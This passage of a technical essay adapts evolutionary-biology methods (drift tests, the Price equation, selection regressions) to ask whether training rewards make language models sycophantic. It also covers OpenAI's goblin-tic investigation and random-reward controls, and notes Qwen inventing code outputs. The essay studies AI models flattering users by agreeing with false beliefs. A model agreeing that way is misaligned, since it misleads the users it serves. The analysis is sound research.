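| Run A | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Run B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

With one interval as the unit of time, the first rescaled change in run A is 0.04/√(2 × 0.20 × 0.80), or 0.071. The other four are 0.050, 0.096, 0.045 and 0.074. The five changes have a mean of 0.0669 and a standard deviation of 0.0203, so t is 0.0669/(0.0203/√5), or about 7.4, with a p-value of 0.002. In run B the rescaled changes are 0.194, −0.138, 0.222, −0.089 and 0.187. Their mean is slightly higher, at 0.075, but their standard deviation is 0.174, so t is about 1.0 and the p-value is 0.39.

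Run A's result is evidence that something pushed agreement upward throughout the run, but it doesn't identify the cause. That could be direct selection, indirect selection, an update bias or, in SFT, examples that contained a lot of agreement. As in the rank test, control behaviors from the same checkpoints can show whether a t of 7.4 is unusual for that training.

### How the test can fail on training data

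The test assumes that changes between checkpoints are independent, but momentum can make them correlated. Deng and colleagues included momentum and the learning-rate schedule in their simulator of how reinforcement learning changes behavior. Suppose the correlation between neighboring changes is 0.5 and halves with each further interval. With five changes, the test's standard error would typically be too small by a factor of about 1.8, and drift alone would produce high t values too often.

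How much momentum matters depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient's weight falls below 1% of its original value after 44 steps. Momentum is therefore a serious problem for checkpoints 10 steps apart but a minor one for checkpoints 500 steps apart. Changes between widely spaced checkpoints could still correlate for other reasons, for example if similar training examples came in long blocks.

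The test can also miss a real trend when the learning rate changes. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a stage, which makes later changes smaller. Suppose agreement goes from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.36, 0.39, 0.405 and 0.41. It rises in every interval, but the changes are so unequal that t is only 2.2 and the p-value is 0.09. A sudden rise is even harder to detect. If the whole increase falls between two checkpoints and agreement is otherwise constant, t is exactly 1, however large the increase. The test could therefore miss a jump like the one in capitulation that Huang and Cai found early in Olmo 3's mid-training.

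Noise in the evaluation creates false reversals. If checkpoint 3 scores too high by chance, the change before it looks too large and the change after it too small. Suppose agreement really rises by 4.2 points per interval, from 20% to 41%, and a tester uses 100 new questions at each checkpoint. At a rate of 30%, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 6.5 points, so agreement would appear to fall in about one interval in four. With 2,000 questions, it would appear to fall in only about one in 500. Run B could therefore be a steady rise with noisy measurements. Feder and colleagues found in simulations that the test remained accurate with samples of 500 but became too conservative with 100 or fewer, so it detected real selection less often.

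### The test applied to English verbs

In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, Newberry and colleagues applied the test outside genetics, using drift as a baseline for changes in English grammar such as the competition between "snuck" and "sneaked". In their 2016 preprint, *Evolutionary forces in language change*, they argue that linguists had largely assumed that selection caused any substantial change of this kind. They followed the past tenses of 36 verbs through 200 years of American texts, and the test rejected drift for only six.

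In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), Karjus, Kirby and colleagues reproduced that result and then changed how they grouped the years. Newberry and colleagues had used periods with roughly equal numbers of examples, so the first period for "light" covered 1810 to 1863 and the last covered 1994 to 2009. Karjus and colleagues tried 13 groupings, including fixed periods such as decades. Most groupings still gave significant results for three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. "Sneak" was significant in almost all the groupings with variable-length periods and in none of those with fixed-length periods. Drift could still explain most of the changes, but the results for many individual verbs depended on how the years were grouped.

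Simulations revealed other problems. Without selection, about 5% of the ungrouped series had a p-value below 0.05, as expected, but grouping raised that share. The test could also miss a rise followed by a fall, or a rapid change with long flat periods before and after it. One S-shaped series had a p-value of 0.02 as a whole, but neither end was significant alone.

The equivalent choices in training are which checkpoints to include and whether to average neighboring ones. Someone who tries every tenth, twentieth and fiftieth checkpoint and reports only the lowest p-value will find too many trends. Averaging helps estimate the behavior rate at the end of a stage, but averaging long blocks of a random walk produces a correlation of about 0.25 between successive changes in the averages. For the frequency increment test, it is therefore safer to use individual checkpoints, with more questions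 each, than averages.

Later methods avoid some of these weaknesses. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) fits an approximation of the Wright–Fisher model to the whole time series and can estimate when the strength of selection changed. The method still assumes that random change behaves like genetic drift, which may not be true of a trained model's weights.

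### Planning the runs and checkpoints

The best remedy is to train several times from the same starting checkpoint with different seeds. Feder and colleagues did something similar with repeated yeast experiments that had only two measurements each. They calculated one rescaled change per experiment and applied the t-test to those changes. Momentum within a run no longer affects the test because the runs are independent, and unequal learning rates no longer affect it because every run follows the same schedule.

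Suppose five runs start at 20% agreement and end at 41%, 36%, 44%, 38% and 40%. The average rise is 19.8 points, and t across the runs is 14.6. If they ended at 41%, 24%, 17%, 36% and 22% instead, the average rise would be 8 points and t only 1.8, with a p-value of 0.15. In either case, the first run could have had run A's smooth curve, with a within-run t of 7.4. That would show a consistent push within that run, but not that the recipe usually produces one.

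The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two recipes at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs approximately

16 × (σ / difference)²

runs. If σ is 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 10 runs per recipe, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 64. Three seeds can expose an unstable result like the one Xu and colleagues found, but they can't establish a small effect.

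A laboratory that can afford only one run of a large model can still repeat the stage on a smaller one, although the smaller model's σ may differ. It should choose the checkpoints before looking at the results and space them evenly, with gaps much longer than the number of steps over which momentum persists. Where possible, it should avoid the warm-up and final decay of the learning rate. It should test every checkpoint on the same questions, with enough questions to keep the standard error well below the expected change per interval. Testing one checkpoint twice will show how much the score varies when the model has not changed.

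## Checking whether the reward favors the behavior

If a behavior becomes steadily more common in every run, something in the training is causing the increase. The reward is the obvious candidate, and a laboratory can check it without training anything, by scoring responses that show the behavior and responses that don't. It is harder to judge how much a given difference in reward should change the behavior, because that also depends on the starting model.

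### From reward to behavior

The optimal policy under a KL penalty reweights each response by exp(reward/β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this to derive an exact expression for the change in any behavior.

Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let *g* be 1 for a response that agrees with the belief and 0 for any other response, so that the average of *g* over the starting model's responses is the starting behavior rate. Write *r* for the reward and *k* for 1/β. A larger *k* means more pressure to raise the reward, because the KL penalty is weaker. The rate after training is

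(average of *g* × exp(*kr*)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(*kr*) and makes the new probabilities sum to one. Subtracting the starting rate gives

change in rate = [average of *g* × exp(*kr*) − (average of *g*) × (average of exp(*kr*))] / Z.

The expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

change in rate = Cov(*g*, exp(*kr*)) / Z.

All the averages are over responses from the starting model. In principle, one can therefore predict the change from samples taken before training begins.

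For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't show, the covariance simplifies to

change in rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z,

where *p* is the starting rate, *m*₁ is the average of exp(*kr*) among agreeing responses and *m*₀ is the same average among the others. When the pressure is low, exp(*kr*) is close to 1 + *kr*, and the result is approximately

change in rate ≈ *k* × Cov(*g*, *r*) = *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × reward gap.

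Suppose every agreeing response earns 0.5 more than every other response, and *k* is 1. A model that agrees 30% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time afterwards, while a model that starts at 2% will reach only 3%. A small rise in a rare behavior can therefore be evidence of as much selection as a large rise in a common one.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the average rate across prompts isn't enough to predict the reward's effect. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time overall. If it agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, the reward in the example raises the rate to 41%. If it always agrees on 30 prompts out of 100 and never on the other 70, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero on every prompt and the same reward changes nothing. An audit therefore needs several responses to each prompt. Shapira and colleagues point out that the reward has almost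 nothing to amplify when a model firmly knows the answer, whatever the user believes. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models much firmer, so a given reward gap should change factual answers less late in post-training than at the start.

### The Price equation

The covariance result closely resembles an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

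change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the value of the trait in each type of organism, and *w* is the type's relative fitness, the factor by which its frequency changes. The first term is positive if types with more of the trait become more common. The second term measures changes in the trait within a type, for example when offspring differ from their parents. It is zero for a behavior that can be identified from the text alone, because a response that agrees with the user still agrees when a later checkpoint writes it. In the training result, exp(*kr*)/Z replaces *w*.

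Frank, however, describes the Price equation as a notation for dividing up a change without assuming what caused it, and *w* stands for whatever actually happened to the frequencies, whereas Shapira and colleagues calculate the change from the reward alone.

The difference affects how to interpret *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, in which Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the Price equation to reinforcement learning. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs had no hints. They then showed the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints each, and measured how much more often it chose a wrong answer when the hint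 named that answer.

After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward. A model that can't do the sum does get more reward on average by following a hint that is right 50% of the time. The reward did not depend on whether an answer matched the hint, so this is a clear case of indirect selection.

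Soubki and colleagues also calculated *w* at each update, as the new probability of a response divided by its old probability, and added up the covariances. The total came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. This mainly confirms that their sampling worked. Because they calculated *w* from the model's actual change, the total would have matched equally well if drift or an update bias had caused it. The evidence that the reward was responsible comes from comparing runs with different hints.

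Another of their experiments comes closer to a neutral baseline. It tracked features, which are patterns of activation that a sparse autoencoder picks out, while Qwen3.5-2B-Base learned to solve math word problems. Before training, the researchers chose the five features whose activation correlated most positively with the reward, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with correlations near zero. Over 20 updates, activation generally rose in the positive group and fell in the negative group. The near-zero features changed temporarily at times but stayed close to their starting levels overall.

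The initial correlations predicted the direction of change but were a poor guide to how long it would last. The features stopped changing after three to five updates, while the model kept improving at the problems. An audit of the starting model can go out of date in the same way, so it is worth repeating on later checkpoints. Repeating it also has mathematical support, because Shapira and colleagues prove that each small increase in pressure changes the behavior in proportion to its covariance with reward under the current policy.

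### Measuring the reward gap

To find out how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the one the model had given. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with a system prompt telling the model to support the user's view and 64 with one telling it to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

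The reward gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, a similar share for all three reward models. On most prompts, the reward favored correcting the user. A laboratory that looked only at the average gap might conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy and miss the large minority of prompts on which it rewarded it.

Generating equal numbers of agreeing and correcting responses gives a precise estimate of the gap even if the model rarely agrees on its own. The formula also requires the rate at which the model agrees on its own, which has to be measured separately, without the special instructions. Those instructions may have changed more than agreement. One was to justify the user's answer and never acknowledge that it might be wrong, which probably made the responses sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring such differences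 in style, and they did not control for length. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy badly. In one, the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

The next experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selection. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This applies the reward without changing any weights, so an update bias can't affect the result. It also has an exact neutral baseline. If agreeing responses have the same distribution of rewards as other responses, the selected response will agree as often as an ordinary one, whatever N is. If ordinary responses agreed 30% of the time and the reward model always ranked agreeing responses first, the best of four would agree 76% of the time, since the chance that none of the four agrees is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

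As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The responses in this test came from a different model than the responses used to measure the gap, so the gap was not just a peculiarity of one model's writing. But the same reward model scored both sets, so the result doesn't show that a gap measured with one reward model predicts the effect of another.

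Shapira and colleagues also found that an SFT model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This is weaker support for the theory. Most prompts had negative gaps, so the number of positive gaps alone would not have predicted an overall increase.

A laboratory without a reward model might try to estimate the gap by counting how often people preferred the agreeing response, but this can give the wrong sign. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the standard type, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that the first beats the second. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% are so bad that they each have a 1% chance. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model will score agreement slightly lower on average.

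Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe any mistake in it. They have not tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up clicks like those OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update are a riskier source of reward than ratings from people who did not write the prompt.

Rewards can also cancel each other out, as they may have done in GPT-4o before its update, so it helps to measure the gap in each one separately.

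### Rare responses with very high rewards

The average gap predicts the direction of change only when the pressure is low. At higher pressure, exp(*kr*) weights the highest rewards more heavily, so a few exceptional responses can outweigh all the others.

Shapira and colleagues show this with a simple case, to which I have added numbers. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing response earns a reward of 1. Of the other responses, 99% earn 0, and the remaining 1% are outstanding explanations of the user's mistake that earn 5. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.05 for the other responses, so the reward gap is 0.95 in favor of agreement.

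| Pressure (*k*) | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 1% |

Mild training makes this model more sycophantic, and strong training almost eliminates the behavior. Best-of-N sampling shows the same reversal. The best of 4 responses agrees 74% of the time, but the best of 1,000 almost never does, because 1,000 responses nearly always include one of the outstanding explanations. The opposite reversal is also possible. A reward that favors correction on average may give very high scores to a rare and very persuasive kind of flattery, which would spread only under strong pressure.

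An audit can miss such responses. If one correction in a hundred is exceptional, a sample of 64 corrections has a 53% chance of containing none of them. Training has a similar limit, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that the model produces. At the start of training in the example, a group of eight responses to a prompt has about a 5% chance of including an outstanding explanation. In a real run, sycophancy might therefore rise for a long time before the reversal, or the run might stop before reaching it.

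For these reasons it is safer to calculate *m*₁ and *m*₀ at the pressure that training will use, in addition to the average gap. A *k* of 1 means very different things for two reward models that rank every response in the same order if one gives scores ten times as far apart. GRPO avoids part of this problem by dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation.

### Separating agreement from what comes with it

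A positive reward gap is evidence of what Sober calls selection of agreement, but not yet of selection for it. Agreeing responses might also be longer, warmer or more confident, and the reward might depend on one of those traits instead. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that the covariance between a trait and fitness cannot by itself distinguish the two.

Biologists usually approach this problem with a method from Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, they were responding in part to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories, and offered measurement as an alternative. They proposed a multiple regression of relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one trait when the others stay the same. If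 the traits are standardized to have a standard deviation of 1, then for any trait *i*

Cov(fitness, trait *i*) = sum over all traits *j* of (correlation of *i* and *j*) × (direct effect of *j*).

The term where *j* is the trait itself is direct selection, and the other terms are indirect selection. Solving these equations together gives the direct effects.

One of Lande and Arnold's examples used 94 stink bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive and 55 dead. In Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, the results for two of the four measurements are as follows, in standard deviations:

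| | Total selection | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thorax | −0.06 | +0.58 |
| Wing | −0.43 | −0.74 |

The regression suggests that a large thorax was a considerable advantage, even though the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the whole group. Bugs with a large thorax also tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and large wings were a serious disadvantage. The wing contributed 0.71 × (−0.74), or −0.53, to the total for the thorax, which nearly cancelled the direct effect.

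Replacing fitness with reward gives the same analysis for a language model. Suppose a laboratory scores many responses and standardizes two traits, agreement and length. Reward has a covariance of 0.20 with agreement and 0.40 with length, and the traits have a correlation of 0.5. The equations are

0.20 = direct effect of agreement + 0.5 × direct effect of length

0.40 = 0.5 × direct effect of agreement + direct effect of length.

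The direct effect is 0 for agreement and 0.40 for length. The reward favors long responses, and agreeing responses score higher only because they tend to be longer. Training would still make the model more sycophantic, but changing how the reward treats agreement would be the wrong remedy. If the reward's covariance with agreement were 0.30, agreement's direct effect would be 0.13, and the other 0.17 would come from length.

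The regression can only account for traits that someone has measured. If the laboratory in the example had not recorded length, it would have attributed a direct effect of 0.20 to agreement. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a regression that included correctness would give hint-following a direct effect of zero, because correctness alone determined the reward. Omitting correctness would make the reward appear to favor hint-following.

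Adding more traits to the regression isn't always an improvement. Suppose raters like agreement because it makes a response feel warm. If the regression includes warmth, it may assign the whole effect to warmth and none to agreement. But a response rewritten to disagree would lose both its warmth and its reward. Agreement raises the reward through warmth, so "no direct effect" would be a misleading summary. Before including a trait, it helps to ask whether it accompanies agreement or results from it. Svensson describes a similar, continuing debate among biologists about whether these regressions reveal causes.

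An experiment can answer the causal question more convincingly. Soubki and colleagues describe one by Andersson (1982) on the long-tailed widowbird, an African species in which males have tail feathers about half a meter long. Andersson cut feathers from some males and glued them to others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. This suggests that a long tail itself improves mating success, since lengthening it changed nothing else about the male. Soubki and colleagues, however, use the bird to illustrate a trait that merely accompanies fitness.

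To test whether the reward favors agreement itself, one can take a response that corrects the user, rewrite it to agree while keeping its length, tone and level of detail, and score both versions. If the reward hardly changes over a few hundred such pairs, the reward gap between ordinary agreeing and correcting responses probably comes from other traits. The rewrites need checking too, because a model asked to change one trait often changes others.

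### What human raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) ran an early regression of this kind on human preferences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, each with a person's choice of the better response. GPT-4 compared the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from all the features together. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, differences between prompts could not distort the result.

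The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset. A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points when the other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthfulness also improved a response's chances. The researchers originally estimated separate effects for matching stated and implied beliefs, but reported a combined effect because the two were too hard to separate for either estimate to be reliable.

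Training can amplify a six-point preference into a much larger change in behavior. If agreement wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, the difference in reward is log(56/44), or 0.24. At a pressure of 1, that raises an agreement rate from 30% to 35%. With a weight of 0.1 on the KL penalty, the pressure is 10 and the rate rises to 83%. Real training would probably change the rate less, because it usually stops short of the ideal policy and other features also affect which responses win.

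The feature is also broader than sycophancy, because users are often right and a response that matches a correct belief is a good answer. Including truthfulness in the regression partly controls for this, but GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness contain errors, so some of the effect attributed to agreement may come from accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used them to test the preference model from Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a short correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. However, the sycophantic responses contained explanations and the short corrections did not. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher, so much of the original result came from a preference for explanation. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the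 sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. This remaining preference is harder to interpret, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 and had not done the same for the corrections.

Best-of-N sampling with this preference model made responses less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat the poem mistake and to praise work that the user liked. Best-of-N results from one model therefore don't reliably predict how training will change another. The comparison doesn't show what caused the increase, because the two procedures started from different models and used different prompts.

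Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. They add that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, which did not happen. Their evidence thus supports the view that training modestly rewarded agreement in a model that already tended to agree. It can't show how much the reward added to the final rate of sycophancy, because the regression measured crowd workers' choices, not the reward Claude 2 received on each response.

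### The goblin investigation

OpenAI went through most of the steps of an audit on a commercial model when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. But a rare word can become more common for many reasons, including a change in what people talk about.

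With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The concentration was a good reason to investigate that personality, but it is not evidence of selection. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. With those instructions, a model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might also have mentioned them more, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may be more likely to ask about fantasy games. Running the model from before reinforcement learning with the same system prompt would have provided a baseline.

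OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then compared the rewards for responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward favored those words in 76.2% of the datasets, which set it apart from the other reward signals. This comparison comes closer to establishing selection than the rest of the investigation does, because it measures the reward that training used and holds the task fixed.

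The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. If the reward ignored creature words, about half of the datasets would favor them by chance. A result of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 in favor. A neutral reward would favor creature words in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time, and the chance of reaching 76.2% would be lower with more datasets. But Codex compared several reward signals, which made it more likely that one would stand out by luck. With 20 neutral signals and 21 datasets, the chance that at least one would reach 16 is about 23%. OpenAI already suspected its personality training before the comparison, which makes luck a less plausible explanation. Scoring a set of control words in the same responses would have tested directly whether the result was due to luck.

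Even a very reliable difference in reward would not show whether the creatures or the playful writing around them caused it. A regression that included playfulness could have helped distinguish the two.

Goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward did not apply. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means nearly equal growth in log-odds. For example, log-odds would rise by about the same amount if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of responses in one condition and from 0.01% to 0.03% in the other. One would expect similar increases if the reward had changed weights that both conditions shared. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This inference is reasonable, but another reward that applied in both conditions, or training examples that often mentioned goblins, could have produced the same pattern.

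In evolutionary biology, Lande and Arnold separated selection from the response to it, which also depends on inheritance. In training, the response depends on how an update made in one situation generalizes to others. An audit of ordinary prompts, without the Nerdy instructions, could have found no reward for goblins while goblins were spreading in the responses to those prompts. This is a reason to audit the rewards used anywhere in training, not only those that apply where the behavior causes trouble. Even that may not be enough, since Blank and colleagues saw capitulation rise during DPO without finding overt examples of it in the preference data.

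OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. That drop is weak evidence about the reward. If Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the goblin mentions, retiring the personality would remove about two thirds of them even if the model stayed the same.

GPT-5.5 is a more informative case. It never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used the goblin words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. A further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a tic more common, the model's responses become SFT data, and the next round of training makes the tic more common again. A laboratory that audited only GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning could have classified the habit as inherited from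 SFT, although a reward had probably put it in the SFT data.

The loop is partly an inference. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so both the old reward and the old data may have contributed, and OpenAI does not say how much each one did. In later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together. This was a sensible repair, but separating their effects would require making each change separately.

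## Training on random rewards as a control

Even if a reward audit shows that a reward favors agreement, and agreement rises during training, the reward may not have caused the whole rise. The training algorithm might have caused some of it whatever the rewards were. To measure the algorithm's effect, a laboratory can repeat the training from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps, but decide each response's reward by coin toss. This is the most literal neutral baseline for reinforcement learning, because it removes selection and leaves nearly everything else in place.

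### Why random rewards cancel out on average

In GRPO, the model writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the responses' advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If all four rewards are the same, all the advantages are zero.

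For each response, there is a direction in which to move the weights to make that response more probable. Leaving clipping aside for the moment, the update is

update = (1/G) × sum over the group of (advantage × direction).

If we toss the coins again for the same four responses, rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 are as likely as 1, 0, 1 and 0. Swapping one set for the other reverses every advantage, so the two sets produce opposite updates. Every set of fair coin tosses has an equally likely opposite, so the average update is zero. The average update is also zero with an unfair coin. The rewards don't depend on what the responses contain, so every response has the same average advantage, and because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, that average must be zero.

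*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model is accurate, most of the responses that random rewards penalize are correct, as are most of those they reward. The explanation that random rewards help such a model because they reward mostly correct responses is therefore inadequate.

Even when the average update is zero, the updates in any one run add up to a random walk, which is drift. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the random updates depends on the model and the prompts as well as the group size, and that the average behavior can change when the average update is zero. Suppose random updates raise a behavior's log-odds by 1 in half the runs and lower them by 1 in the other half. A rate of 10% then becomes 23% or 4%, which averages nearly 14%. Measuring the baseline is therefore safer than assuming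 it is zero.

### How clipping gives random rewards a direction

After the model has written a batch of responses, GRPO usually updates it several times before asking for new ones. Shao and colleagues used batches of 1,024 responses and made eight updates with each batch. To keep the model from moving too far on old responses, GRPO borrows a rule called clipping from an earlier algorithm, PPO. For each token it calculates

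ratio = token's probability now / token's probability when the model wrote it

and then maximizes the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With a typical ε of 0.2, the clipped term no longer raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds 1.2, or lowers the probability of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio is below 0.8.

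Within these limits, random upward and downward pushes still cancel. Above 1.2, the algorithm discards the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, the average push is upward.

The limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a token starts with a probability of 0.85, so its limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping pushes it down after a rise of just over 0.4 percentage points. In log-odds, the unlikely token leaves its range after rising by 0.19, while the likely token must fall by 0.98 to leave its range.

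Clipping thus keeps rare choices rare while letting common ones become more probable. If this effect is strong enough, a model's common habits will become more common under random rewards. That would be an update bias, the counterpart of biased gene conversion in genetics.

### A habit that spread without being rewarded

Shao and colleagues tried random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards raised it by 21.4, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1. The eventual gain from random rewards was 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70% or 0.1%, although the speed of improvement varied. When the chance was zero, training changed nothing. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained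 little from random rewards or got worse.

A neutral baseline for behavior needs to measure habits as well as scores, as Shao and colleagues did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in the middle of a solution and then makes up the output, because it can't run the code. It did this in 65.0% of its responses before training and in as many as 95.6% during training on random rewards, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. In the ideal formula for training with a KL penalty, that rise would require a reward gap of 2.5β, but the gap here was zero.

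Ordinary training would have hidden this. Before training, the model was right in 60.9% of the responses that used code and 28.0% of those that didn't. A reward audit would have shown that rewarding correct answers favored code by 0.33, and if code then became more common, indirect selection would have seemed to explain all of the increase.

Under correct rewards, code use rose sharply at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. After 150 steps, the model used code on 47% of the test problems under correct rewards and on 82% under random ones. The estimated effect of correct rewards therefore depends on the baseline: they lowered code use by 18 points compared with the starting rate, but by 35 points compared with the random-reward run. These figures come from single runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

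Writing code more often explains part of the model's improvement in mathematics. If responses with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising code use to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. Writing code does not help some other models. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without.

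### Does clipping explain the gains?

Shao and colleagues first offered clipping as a hypothesis, but in a February 2026 revision they present it as the explanation. Their main evidence is that random rewards no longer reliably raised accuracy or code use when they disabled clipping. Two of their three ways of disabling it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the model had less opportunity to change. The third only removed clipping from the formula, and the results then varied widely between seeds, with some runs reaching high accuracy.

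Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with nearly identical settings and reached the opposite conclusion. The model often improved in runs without clipping and could get worse in runs with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution.

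The comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger part averages to zero. After n steps, random steps of length 17 typically add up to a distance of 17√n, while steps of length 1 that all point the same way add up to n. The second distance is greater once n passes 289, and Shao and colleagues' runs had 2,400 updates. Clipping won't push in exactly the same direction every time, but its small size alone doesn't rule it out.

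The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence that clipping was not the only cause. Mao and colleagues also found gains in a set of 55 runs in which no token crossed a clipping limit. Clipping may still have helped spread the code habit. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's output steadily more predictable, while the output became less predictable without it.

### Memorized problems and low starting scores

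Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

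Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance on these problems, whereas random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 10.2 points, but most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, which is more recent than the model.

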